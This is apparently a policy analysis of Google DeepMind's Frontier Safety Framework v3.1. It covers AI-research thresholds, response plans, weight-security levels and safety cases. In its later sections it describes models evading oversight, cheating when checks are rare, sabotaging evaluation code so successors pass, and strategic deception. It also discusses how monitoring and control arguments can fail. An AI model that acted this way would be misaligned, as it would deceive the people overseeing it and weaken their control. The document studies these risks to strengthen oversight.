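Neither finding establishes whether a model has reached a threshold. The first finding is about the speed of research, while the acceleration threshold compares AI progress with historical rates. The second finding is even less directly related to its threshold. It shows that humans remain involved in Google's work at present, but the automation threshold depends on what the model *can* do, and a company might keep people involved in work that a model could do alone. Google DeepMind gives its assessment against the two thresholds in section 3.4.1.3.

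The first finding is also hard to interpret alongside METR's estimate, from the same month, that the pace of model improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR looked at how fast models improved, while Google looked at whether research had sped up from end to end. That difference may not explain the whole gap, because METR tentatively attributes most of the increase to AI assistance. Google may be getting less help from its models than Anthropic is, or it may set a high bar for "significant".

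### Models in use before the full assessment

Google could finish training a model in January, give it to its research teams in February and release it to the public in June. The current schedule would require Google to do the full assessment before the June release, but not before its research teams start using the model in February. If Google kept the model for its own use, the schedule would never require the full assessment.

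The lighter checks don't close this gap. They are meant to show whether a later version has changed since the last full assessment, and the first version of a new model has no earlier assessment of its own to compare with.

The rule on high-risk internal use doesn't close this gap either, because it applies to models that have reached a CCL or TCL, and Google may not know whether a model has reached one until after the assessment. Google must explicitly decide that the risk would be acceptable even in the worst case before giving an untested model to ten trusted testers outside the company, but no equivalent requirement applies to giving the same model to hundreds of its own researchers. For this category of risk, the internal use could easily be more dangerous.

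Google could reply that it doesn't wait for a model's release to test it. Google DeepMind says it manages risk "throughout the model development process", on various checkpoints, before and after deployment. It tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, and said in its report on that model that the end of a pretraining run could also trigger tests of general capability. The previous model's results also offer some reassurance, because if last year's model was far below the alert threshold, this year's is probably not far above it.

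This is a decent reply for ordinary practice, and Google may well test its new models before its researchers rely on them. But its promise to manage risk throughout development is qualified by "as appropriate", so it doesn't set a date for testing. Results from the previous model are also least reassuring when a new pretraining run produces an unusually large jump in capability, which is when an early test would be most useful. A requirement to complete the ML R&D part of the assessment before high-risk internal use would solve most of the problem, though that assessment couldn't include evidence from Google's own use of the new model.

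### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Even when Google tests a model before releasing it, the public may not see the results until later. In late March 2025, Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break Google's promises to the US government and at international summits. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited Google's commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and to a G7 code of conduct in 2024. At a summit in Seoul, Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge of public transparency.

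Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It didn't answer Fortune's question about whether it had submitted the model to the UK or US government's AI safety institute, although it had let the UK institute evaluate earlier Gemini models.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available and said that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". People could therefore use the model, which Google called its most advanced for complex tasks, before they could read how it had done on tests of dangerous capabilities.

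If Google's reply was accurate, it tested the model before releasing the preview, and it later concluded that the model was below the AI research thresholds. The complaint was that Google treated the preview as a release when scheduling tests, but waited for general availability to publish the detailed report. For those first weeks, outsiders had only Google's word that the tests had happened and that the results were acceptable.

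The current framework specifies when Google must test a model but sets no deadline for publishing the results. When Google uses a model only internally, there is also no public launch to prompt journalists to ask for the model card.

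## What a response plan contains and when it starts

Google draws up a response plan when a model crosses the alert threshold for a CCL. No Gemini model up to 3.8 Flash has crossed the threshold for AI research, and Google doesn't seem to have published a response plan for that area. The procedure is easier to see with cyber attacks and biological weapons, where Gemini models have come much closer to the thresholds.

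### From alert to plan

After an alert, Google DeepMind first works out how far the model is from the CCL and what risk it already poses, with help from internal and external experts "as needed". (Google doesn't say when it would need outsiders, what they would do or what they would get to see, which is one of the complaints in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.)

Google bases the plan on that analysis. Most plans will mainly apply mitigations, but Google can also move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the CCL. Moving the threshold can make sense because an alert is supposed to go off just before a model reaches a CCL. If a model sets it off while still far from the CCL, the tests were probably too easy, and every later model will set it off too. For example, if Google had put its AI research alert at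 the human score on RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed it, although Google judged that model unable to speed up AI progress substantially.

Google might mistakenly set an alert too close to a CCL, which would give it less warning. If the CCL corresponds to a score of 100 and models gain 2 points a month, an alert at 80 gives Google ten months' warning, while an alert at 90 gives it five. Because the AI research alert is unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had moved it.

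### Which model the plan is for

Google DeepMind's glossary describes response plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL". Google may not have to do anything about the model that set off the alert. A model can pass an alert threshold without reaching a CCL or TCL, and Google treats a model that has reached neither as acceptable for deployment and further development. It can therefore keep using and releasing that model while preparing for the next one.

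This makes sense for weapons and cyber attacks, because the current model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm and does little to speed up development of the next one. It makes less sense for AI research, because Google would probably use the model that triggered the alert to help build the model it is preparing for. The better the current model is at research, the less time Google has to prepare. The alert does not require Google to reduce its use of the model in the meantime.

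### What Google leaves open

Google sets no deadline or minimum content for a response plan, and version 3.1 doesn't specify who approves it. Under an earlier version, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google's corporate governance bodies were to review and approve the plan.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said the response plan might involve putting deployment on hold if "readily available mitigations" were not enough for a model that had set off an alert. Version 3.1 has no such sentence, but external deployment of a model that has reached a CCL must still wait until Google judges the risk acceptable. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, likewise said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if Google found it was reaching a CCL without appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching".

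Google may also wait until a model reaches a CCL before choosing specific mitigations. It reasons that it can't always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier, and it wants to take account of the threats at the time. Waiting is reasonable for safeguards that depend on how a particular model behaves, but a response plan is meant to have measures ready, so work on the slow ones should start before a model reaches the CCL. An engineer might rewrite a monitor's instructions in an afternoon, whereas changing who can access the weights across a company of Google's size could take many months.

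Google says that, "where appropriate", it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold. Its response to the cyber alert suggests that it does.

### The cyber alert of 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks in 2025 without reaching the CCL. Google's response plan was to test more often and speed up its work on mitigations, according to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

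More frequent testing shortens the time a model could be over the CCL before Google finds out. That time could be almost six months if Google tests every six months, but at most a month if it tests monthly. Working faster on mitigations makes them more likely to be ready when Google finds out. Neither measure restricts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is consistent with the glossary's description of a response plan as a plan for future models.

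Google continued the extra testing on later models. Gemini 3 Pro was also above the cyber alert threshold. When Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, it found no material gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro that mattered for the framework, so it mostly relied on the older model's results. It still ran additional cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold, and found the new model was still below the CCL, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). If Google handled AI research the same way, an alert would lead it to test even minor releases that it would otherwise have assessed using their predecessors' results.

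The alert also came early enough to be useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March 2025, and by November Google had reported that its successor had also passed the alert threshold. Argon, the first model that Google could not rule out as having reached the cyber CCL, followed in the autumn of 2026. Google therefore had between 10 and 18 months to prepare.

### When Google cannot rule a threshold out

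In October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyber attacks. Version 3.1 has rules on acceptable risk for models that Google assesses as having reached a threshold and for models that it assesses as not having reached one, but no separate rule for uncertain cases like this. In practice, Google treats such a model as though it had reached the CCL.

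The in-between cases arise because tests for dangerous abilities are usually easier than the dangerous tasks themselves, partly because nobody wants to carry out those tasks as a test. A model that can't answer questions about growing a pathogen almost certainly can't help someone turn one into a weapon, so failing the test is evidence that the model is safe. But a model that answers every question might still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. Once models improve enough to pass, Google no longer has that evidence of safety, but it still can't conclude that they are dangerous.

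Ruling out a capability takes some effort even when the model is weak. For Google to be 95% confident that a model succeeds at a task less than 10% of the time, the model would have to fail about 29 independent attempts in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If it succeeded once, Google would have to run many more attempts.

It seems right to treat doubtful cases as dangerous when missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. But the label isn't very informative, because it could apply whether Google thinks a model has a 5% or a 95% chance of being over the CCL.

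For Argon, Google wrote safety cases for both dangers, as it must when a model has reached a CCL. It also widened access in stages, starting with cybersecurity defenders (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 30 September 2026). This gives defenders a chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing for both dangers and how well Google's safeguards hold up against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

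King had told Axios in mid-July that Google had not yet reached the threshold. Less than three months later, Google could no longer be sure of that for Argon. King may still have been right at the time, since Argon may have had abilities that earlier models lacked. Google has already released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored higher than Argon on all three cyber benchmarks in Google DeepMind's published comparison, with 54.8% against 42.0% on ExploitGym. Google would need a very good reason to rule out the cyber CCL for Carbon if it couldn't do so for Argon.

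### Stealth and situational awareness

Argon also had a "cannot rule out" result for a threshold much closer to AI research, the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. This is the lower threshold in the same risk category, and it concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade basic oversight. For example, a model has some of both abilities if it can work out which of its actions Google logs and then act in a way that Google doesn't log.

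Argon passed 14 of Google's 15 challenges for these abilities, and Google concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the TCL. Google could hardly have concluded otherwise, since one failure in 15 is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The challenges tested what Argon can do, so the result doesn't show that it would try to escape oversight in ordinary use.

(The definition of this TCL already includes the words "cannot rule out", so Google can't rule out that Argon has reached the level at which, without further safeguards, it can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and complains that it is unclear which evaluations would settle the matter. The 15 challenges at least partly answer that complaint.)

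Google sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so it doesn't have to issue an alert or prepare a response plan before a model reaches this TCL. Once a model does, Google DeepMind promises to periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, but doesn't specify how often. The assessments must cover high-risk internal use, and may consider the model's abilities, its tendency to misbehave and Google's defences against it. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it has to add safeguards. Its example is monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

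Google DeepMind says it is adding this kind of safeguard to Argon by deploying monitoring that reads the model's chain of thought, watches its actions and stops it when necessary. It says it is also isolating and sealing its sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments in which models run, before high-risk training or evaluations begin. The Argon safety report includes a roughly ten-page "holistic assessment" of loss-of-control risks, which is presumably the first of the periodic assessments or something close to it.

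The requirements are lighter than those for a CCL. Google doesn't have to write a safety case, and it recommends no particular security level. It can accept the risk without relying on deployment mitigations if it judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That judgement is hardest for these models, because a model with good situational awareness may behave well only when it can tell it is being tested.

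In one respect, though, the TCL is stricter than an AI research alert. Google can keep using a model for research as before after an alert, but once a model has reached the TCL, Google has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before any high-risk internal use, including automating AI research. Later Gemini models will probably be at least as good as Argon at stealth, so Google may have to make that judgement for all of them, whether or not they set off an AI research alert.

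### How an AI research alert might go

Going by these cases, Google would respond to an AI research alert by testing more often and speeding up its mitigations. If it later couldn't rule out that a model had reached the CCL, it would write a safety case. Google has already followed this whole procedure for cyber attack capabilities, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would work as well for AI research.

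Many of Google's measures against cyber attacks take effect when it releases a model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, ban accounts and give defenders access first. An AI research alert would mostly concern how Google's own researchers use a model, which they can do before any release, so a promise not to launch it wouldn't stop them from using it. There is also no safer group to give the model to first.

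Google may also have less time to respond than the 10 to 18 months it had for cyber attacks, because AI could speed up progress from the alert to the CCL. A gap that would take 12 months to close at the current pace would take six if AI doubled the pace immediately, or about nine if the pace rose steadily and doubled over a year.

It is also unclear how Google would apply "cannot rule out" to the acceleration threshold. If Google estimated a range as wide as METR's for Anthropic (1.1x to 2.9x) and took "substantially" to mean 2x, it couldn't rule out that it had crossed the threshold. It would then need a safety case if it followed the reasoning it applied to Argon's biology and cyber results. But version 3.1 doesn't commit Google to that reasoning, and Google could instead decide that such uncertain evidence doesn't "indicate" that the model has reached the CCL.

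The stealth result is probably the best guide, because it concerns the same risk category and includes Google's internal use. Google responded by adding safeguards at a level of risk below severe. But researchers can still use a model that is being monitored. A response plan for AI research might require them to use their best model less while their competitors used theirs more, and none of these cases shows what Google would do then.

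They also don't show how quickly Google could improve its security. Google recommends security level 2+ for the weapons and cyber CCLs, but level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. Preparing for those levels could easily be the slowest part of the plan.

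## Security levels 3 and 4 for model weights

Levels 3 and 4 come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND. The report grades protection from 1 to 5 according to the attackers each level should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials.

RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can skip most of the difficult work of building a frontier model. It cites an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The thief would need only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights.

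Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so big. A leading model takes up terabytes, so a company can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold it. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the company much more time to notice the theft.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where Google recommends it |
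|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | As "2+", for the weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Acceleration threshold |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as state agencies | Automation threshold |
| 5 | The same organisations when the theft is a top priority | Nowhere |

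RAND identified 38 distinct ways attackers could get at a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

Google doesn't recommend level 5 for anything, which is a little surprising. A government that learned of a model able to automate AI research might well make stealing it a top priority, and level 5 is meant for that kind of threat. But RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, so perhaps no company could have followed a recommendation of level 5.

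### What the levels would involve

Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's extension of RAND's level 2, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The company's examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, searches of training data for signs of tampering, and staff who hunt for intruders and respond to incidents around the clock.

Google lists further measures for levels 3 and 4 in a one-sentence footnote each. For level 3, they may include preventing unilateral access, hardening infrastructure and stopping data from leaving. Preventing unilateral access means that no employee can get at the weights alone, for example because a colleague has to approve each request. Level 4 may add isolating the weights, better data centre security, more hardening and a smaller attack surface (fewer places where an attacker could get in).

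Levels 2+ and 3 both deal with insiders and serious criminals, so it isn't obvious what a company gains by moving from one to the other. Google evidently considers 2+ weaker, because it justifies 2+ for models that could help with biological weapons partly by saying that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be as capable as the attackers RAND assigns to level 3. The difference may be in how much each measure can withstand. Background checks make a company less likely to hire a thief, while a ban on unilateral access should also stop a thief who passed the checks.

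Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its benchmarks, the concrete measures that RAND recommends for meeting those goals. RAND warns that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a fixed list would go out of date as attacks changed. But RAND also wanted companies and policymakers to share an understanding of "how an organization's security measures translate into actual security". If Google announced that it had reached level 3, outsiders would know which attackers it claimed to stop but have no agreed list to check the claim against.

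RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but Google also wants its security measures to prevent tampering and to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. Tampering could be especially harmful in a research model, because a hidden flaw might spread to every model it helped to build. Google acknowledges that RAND didn't design the scale for the AI research thresholds, but calls it the most useful reference in the area.

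### Why AI research gets higher levels than weapons

Google's main reason is that a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen model that can automate AI research to build models that are better at everything, including cyber attacks and weapons, whereas stealing a model that is good at cyber attacks would help just with those attacks. Google DeepMind warns that the thief might quickly reach abilities "much more powerful than those in the other CCLs", and that the result could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence.

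Google also weighs security against innovation. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyber attacks, but it expects defenders to automate their work as well, and concludes that security above level 2+ would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile. It reasons similarly about manipulation, where harm would come more slowly and society could adapt. For automated AI research, it recommends "exceptional security" even though this may hinder innovation substantially.

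Google's recommendation for the acceleration threshold is a compromise. Someone who stole a model that had reached this threshold could develop more dangerous models faster, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. But Google expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights would be worth less without its tools for running experiments and the staff who know which results to trust.

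This argument works well for a thief who is starting from nothing, but less well for one who already runs an AI laboratory. Such a laboratory could put the stolen model into its existing workflows, and it has the chips to run experiments. If a state is helping it, level 3 is not meant to keep it out. So Google's recommendation may not cover the thieves who could do the most with a model that accelerates AI research. Level 3 would still help if they tried to buy the weights from an employee.

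If the workflows matter that much, attackers have reason to steal them too. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They consider these harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A researcher can easily explain a new training method from memory but could not recite two terabytes of weights.

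Know-how is also valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of improvements would be like multiplying the thief's computing power by 2.8 (2^(12/8)). They give know-how its own five security levels, and note that a company might reasonably keep its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. Google DeepMind recommends levels only for weights. It presumably protects its research methods for commercial reasons, but its argument for stopping at level 3 would be stronger if it also said how well it plans to protect the workflows.

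### How firm the recommendations are

Google recommends each level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", but it also uses the levels to decide whether the risk from its own models is acceptable. Once a model reaches an AI research threshold, either its security must meet the recommended level or Google must "otherwise assess" that the security is adequate, so the strictness of this requirement depends partly on what Google counts as adequate.

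One of its examples is security that matches or exceeds that of other models with similar abilities or risks. This is sensible if anyone can already download an equally capable model, because a thief would then gain little by stealing Google's. RAND likewise says that a company choosing a security level should consider whether comparable abilities are available elsewhere. But Google's wording doesn't require the other model to be public. If three companies each kept a similar model at level 2, each could point to the other two and call its own security adequate, even though the recommended level is 3 and no thief has any of the models yet.

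Google may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so it would be odd to require level 3 for weights that Google planned to release. The exception is much harder to justify for a model that can automate AI research. Google recommends level 4 for such a model on the grounds that unrestricted access to it could be catastrophic, and nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded.

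Google DeepMind sets what may be a further condition for level 4, emphasising that the level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It doesn't say what it will do if the rest of the field declines. It could go ahead alone, or it could treat the others' refusal as a reason to settle for less, which its general rule on adequate security would allow.

Google also says it may adjust the levels as its understanding of the risks changes, and that the measures behind them will evolve. It says its security may often exceed the recommended levels, but it doesn't commit to exceeding them.

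A critic could fairly say that these exceptions leave very little of the commitment. Google complies as long as it judges its own security adequate, whatever level an outside expert would assign. It would clearly break the commitment only if it judged its security inadequate and carried on anyway. The recommendations still give Google's security teams a target, and critics could cite them if Google reaches the automation threshold with level 2 security. But they don't bind Google to levels 3 and 4, even though a quick reading of the table of thresholds suggests that they do.

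### Google's argument about acting alone

Google's defence is that its security does society much good only if other developers provide similar protection. Suppose, for illustration, that Google and two other companies have equally capable research models, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). If Google alone cuts its own chance to 1%, the chance of at least one theft falls only to about 20%. If all three companies do so, it falls to about 3%. Google might achieve even less by acting alone, since a thief who finds one company too difficult can try another.

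If Google alone tightened security, its research might slow while its rivals carried on as before. Those rivals might then reach the automation threshold first, with weaker protection for their model weights. Even a company that cares about theft could therefore doubt that acting alone would make the world safer.

However, the argument depends on other companies having similar models. If Google were the only company with a model that could automate AI research, a thief couldn't steal one from anyone else. In the example, Google could then cut the total risk from 10% to 1% by itself. Google therefore has less reason to wait for its rivals the further ahead of them it is.

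Every company can also make the same argument, and if they all wait for one another, none will improve its security. Google could partly avoid this by making a conditional promise, such as keeping a model that can automate AI research at level 4 until someone else releases one of similar ability. That would address its concern about protecting a model when similar ones are freely available, without letting one company's poor security excuse another's.

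METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 companies whose policies cover the security of model weights, though such a policy need not commit a company to anything like level 4. Open models are a bigger obstacle to the field-wide protection Google hopes for. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier models from China have openly available weights. If one of them reached the acceleration threshold, Google could reasonably conclude that guarding an equivalent model at level 3 achieved little.

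### What level Google meets today

Google doesn't seem to have published which security level it currently meets. It describes its security as state of the art and says it tests and improves its infrastructure through measures such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a chapter on safety and security mitigations, with headings on training, safeguards during use, account enforcement, control of the model and trusted access, but none on protecting weights.

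Google treats Argon as though it had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyber attacks, so the recommended security level is 2+. If Google followed its own rules, it either met that level or judged that something else was adequate, but outsiders can't tell which.

In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier labs are just finishing level 2 and moving on to level 3, and that a few may have started on parts of level 4. This is one person's estimate for the labs as a group, and the speaker says none of it is publicly stated. If it is about right and Google is typical, Google is close to the level it recommends for acceleration and more than a full level below the one it recommends for automation.

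### How long levels 3 and 4 would take

In 2024, RAND listed several urgent security measures and judged that companies could carry out most of them within about a year if they made them a priority. The measures include keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, hardening the interfaces through which people use the model, and hiring outsiders to simulate serious attacks. No frontier company had fully implemented these measures at the time. Many of them resemble Google's measures for levels 2+ and 3, so about a year seems a reasonable guess for how long much of level 3 would take.

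RAND suggested that developing and installing defences against the most capable attackers might take around five years. Its examples include isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. That estimate fits level 5 best, and level 4 would presumably take between one and five years.

If so, Google can't safely wait for an alert before starting. The cyber alert can have given at most about 18 months' warning. If an AI research alert gave the same and level 4 took three years, Google would have to start 18 months before the alert, or earlier if AI sped up progress in the meantime. Better AI might speed up some of the security work too, but it would help less with building a secure data centre or vetting hundreds of employees.

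RAND's researchers describe the burden mainly as disruption. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a company protecting know-how at levels 4 and 5 might need shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some measures might be impossible without government help. Level 4 for weights should be less disruptive, because a company can restrict access to a set of files without restricting every conversation about them. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might eventually need these levels to start planning now for the measures that take a long time.

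Level 3 is easier to work under. For know-how, it is expected to add meaningful protection against insiders and organised crime, and a company could achieve it while still looking much like a normal one. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes how security staff at AI companies already face a tension at lower levels between improving protection and not slowing development. An outside task force is working on turning level 5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

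### What security cannot limit

Level 4 security would make the weights very hard to steal, but even perfect security wouldn't limit how Google itself used the model. Its researchers could still run as many copies as their chips allowed and have them all work on the next model. Security is a good way to keep a research model from spreading to malicious people, but it doesn't keep AI development slow enough for governments and other institutions to follow.

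Securing the weights also does little about a model that sabotages the research it is supposed to be doing. Such a model doesn't need to steal anything or break in, because Google has given it access to the code and experiments. Rules on who can copy the weights might stop it from escaping, but they wouldn't stop it from writing a subtle bug into its successor's training software.

A security shortfall might affect further development, but a model that meets the recommended level can take on as much of Google's research as before. Strict security might slow that research by making the model more awkward to work with, though Google considers this a drawback and its engineers will try to keep the slowdown small. Any limit on the model's research work has to come from the deployment mitigations and from the safety case that Google must write before high-risk internal use.

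## Safety case review before high-risk internal use

A research model can do harm inside Google before it is released, so Google requires a review, supported by a safety case, before "high-risk" internal use of a model that has reached an AI research threshold.

Harm from internal use can also take a long time to appear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a misaligned model that helps maintain the software Google uses to test models for danger. The model slightly loosens a scoring rule, and the engineers who check the change approve it because they trust code written by AI. Months later, Google tests a more capable model against the looser rule, and the model passes. Barrett and colleagues rate the plausibility of such scenarios as low to moderate but rising, partly because Google DeepMind already uses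 models to write and review safety-critical code.

### From "large scale" to "high-risk"

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required a safety case review before "large scale internal deployment" but didn't define "large scale". Version 3.1 instead requires the review before "high-risk internal deployment", and the glossary's examples of this include automating ML R&D.

Google left this change out of its list of what was new in version 3.1. The new phrase may come from the old chapter on misalignment, where Google suggested automated monitoring for "high-stakes internal deployments".

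The two wordings would probably cover different uses of a model that has reached an AI research threshold:

| Internal use | "Large scale" (3.0) | "High-risk" (3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers let the model run AI experiments by itself | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A small team uses it to build internal security systems | Probably not covered | Covered |
| 100,000 employees use it to summarise email | Covered | Probably not covered |
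| Thousands of engineers use it to write ordinary product code | Covered | Unclear |

For AI research, the new wording is mostly an improvement. Ten people could direct thousands of copies of a model, so the number of employees using it is a poor measure of how much research it does. Under the old wording, Google could have called such a deployment small.

The new wording may let through some widespread uses that look routine but aren't safe. In one scenario from Barrett and colleagues, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live service. A colleague approves the change without spotting the danger, and the service fails for airlines, hospitals and payment companies. Scale can also create risks of its own, because many copies of a model that each have a little access might together have access to almost everything. Google can still consider the size of a deployment in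 its assessment, but for internal uses it has to do the assessment only if it has already classed the use as high-risk.

### The procedure

Google DeepMind sets out the same steps for high-risk internal use as for external release.

1. Google develops deployment mitigations, which may include passing suspicious cases to people.
2. It tests the safeguards with automated evaluations, people who try to defeat them, and research into how harm could come about.
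3. It writes a residual risk assessment, and goes back to improve the safeguards if too much risk remains.
4. If the model has reached a CCL, it adds a safety case.
5. The governance function decides whether the deployment can go ahead.
6. Google may revise the assessment, the safeguards or the safety case after deployment, for example because of an incident. It sends material changes to the safety case back to the governance function.

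The assessment may weigh:

- how effective the safeguards are, including against the model itself
- how likely misuse or misalignment is, and how bad the consequences would be
- whether the model could become more capable after the assessment
- whether someone, or the model, could get around the safeguards or switch them off, and what would follow
- the scope of the deployment
- the model's tendency to misbehave, and the record of similar incidents.

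How well a monitor prevents harm depends partly on what people do when it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor has a 99% chance of catching each harmful action, independent of the others. If a model makes 100 attempts and Google only blocks the ones it catches, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If Google instead shuts the model down after the first catch, the chance falls to 1%, because the first attempt would have to get past the monitor. A good safety case would therefore have to cover how people respond to an alarm as well as how often the monitor catches harmful actions.

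For weapons and cyber attacks, Google may also consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and less well protected. It leaves this out of its list of factors for AI research. That seems right, since a rival's poorly guarded model doesn't make Google's model less likely to sabotage Google's research.

The safety case had a bigger role in version 3.0. The whole assessment took the form of a safety case, and the governance function had to find it adequate. In version 3.1, the safety case supplements the residual risk assessment, and the governance function has to find the risk acceptable. The practical difference may be small, but under the old rule the governance function should have rejected a weak safety case even if it agreed with the conclusion. Google also dropped the word "reliably" from its statement that the process would prevent it from deploying models with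 unacceptable risks. But version 3.1 is firmer about the conditions for accepting a risk, which it introduces with "if" instead of "if, for example".

### What a safety case looks like

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments that a safety case can make into four kinds:

- inability: the model couldn't cause the harm
- control: safeguards would stop the model if it tried
- trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but wouldn't
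- deference: the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that it has good reason to trust.

Google hasn't published a safety case for a model that has reached an AI research threshold, but it has published a related one. In its definition of a safety case, Google DeepMind refers readers to a paper by its own researchers, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. They make an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which goes roughly like this:

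1. A misaligned model inside the company would most likely cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.
2. To do that, it would need basic situational awareness *and* stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
4. It is therefore almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend.

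The argument doesn't require proving that the model is aligned, which is much harder. It also holds if the model lacks just one of the two abilities.

Phuong and colleagues reason in step 2 that ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If Google oversees a model about as closely, the model would need comparable skill to do either.

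Step 3 depends on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind describes one of each in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. In the stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent that can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations, so the model gets its best score by working out when it can cheat. In the awareness test, the task needs a longer answer than the model's settings let it write at once. The model passes only if it notices the limit and changes its own settings.

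### Why the argument expires

An inability argument works only until the model gains the ability. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues published one that they expected to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months. Google reran most of their tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. By October 2026, Argon was passing nearly all of Google's tests of this kind.

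Barrett and colleagues point out that AI companies are trying to build many of the abilities that such an argument says a model lacks. An agent can do more useful work if it understands its surroundings, and a chatbot is better if it can work out what the user is thinking. Stealth draws on planning and creativity, which are useful for other tasks too. Google can therefore undermine its own safety case by improving its product.

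The Gemini 3 Pro report shows how heavily Google DeepMind had relied on its models' limited abilities when judging their safety. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this could affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness. That argument would be hard to make for a model with Argon's abilities.

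Google DeepMind would then need to argue that the model is under control or that it can be trusted. It seems to be preparing to do so. Its safety report on Argon includes a section on AI control, an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach, and about three pages on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risks.

A control argument can also stop being valid. If Google relies on reading a model's written reasoning, that reasoning has to stay readable and reflect what the model is really doing. Google DeepMind checked this for Gemini 3 Pro and rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. Those are good results, but Gemini 3 Pro was bad at stealth, so they may not hold for a model that is better at it.

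In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had a separate, exploratory level for models that might undermine human control even while the company monitored their outputs. It said it was still researching what to do about them. The company dropped that level in version 3.1, so it no longer has a threshold for when monitoring stops being enough.

### What outside reviewers found

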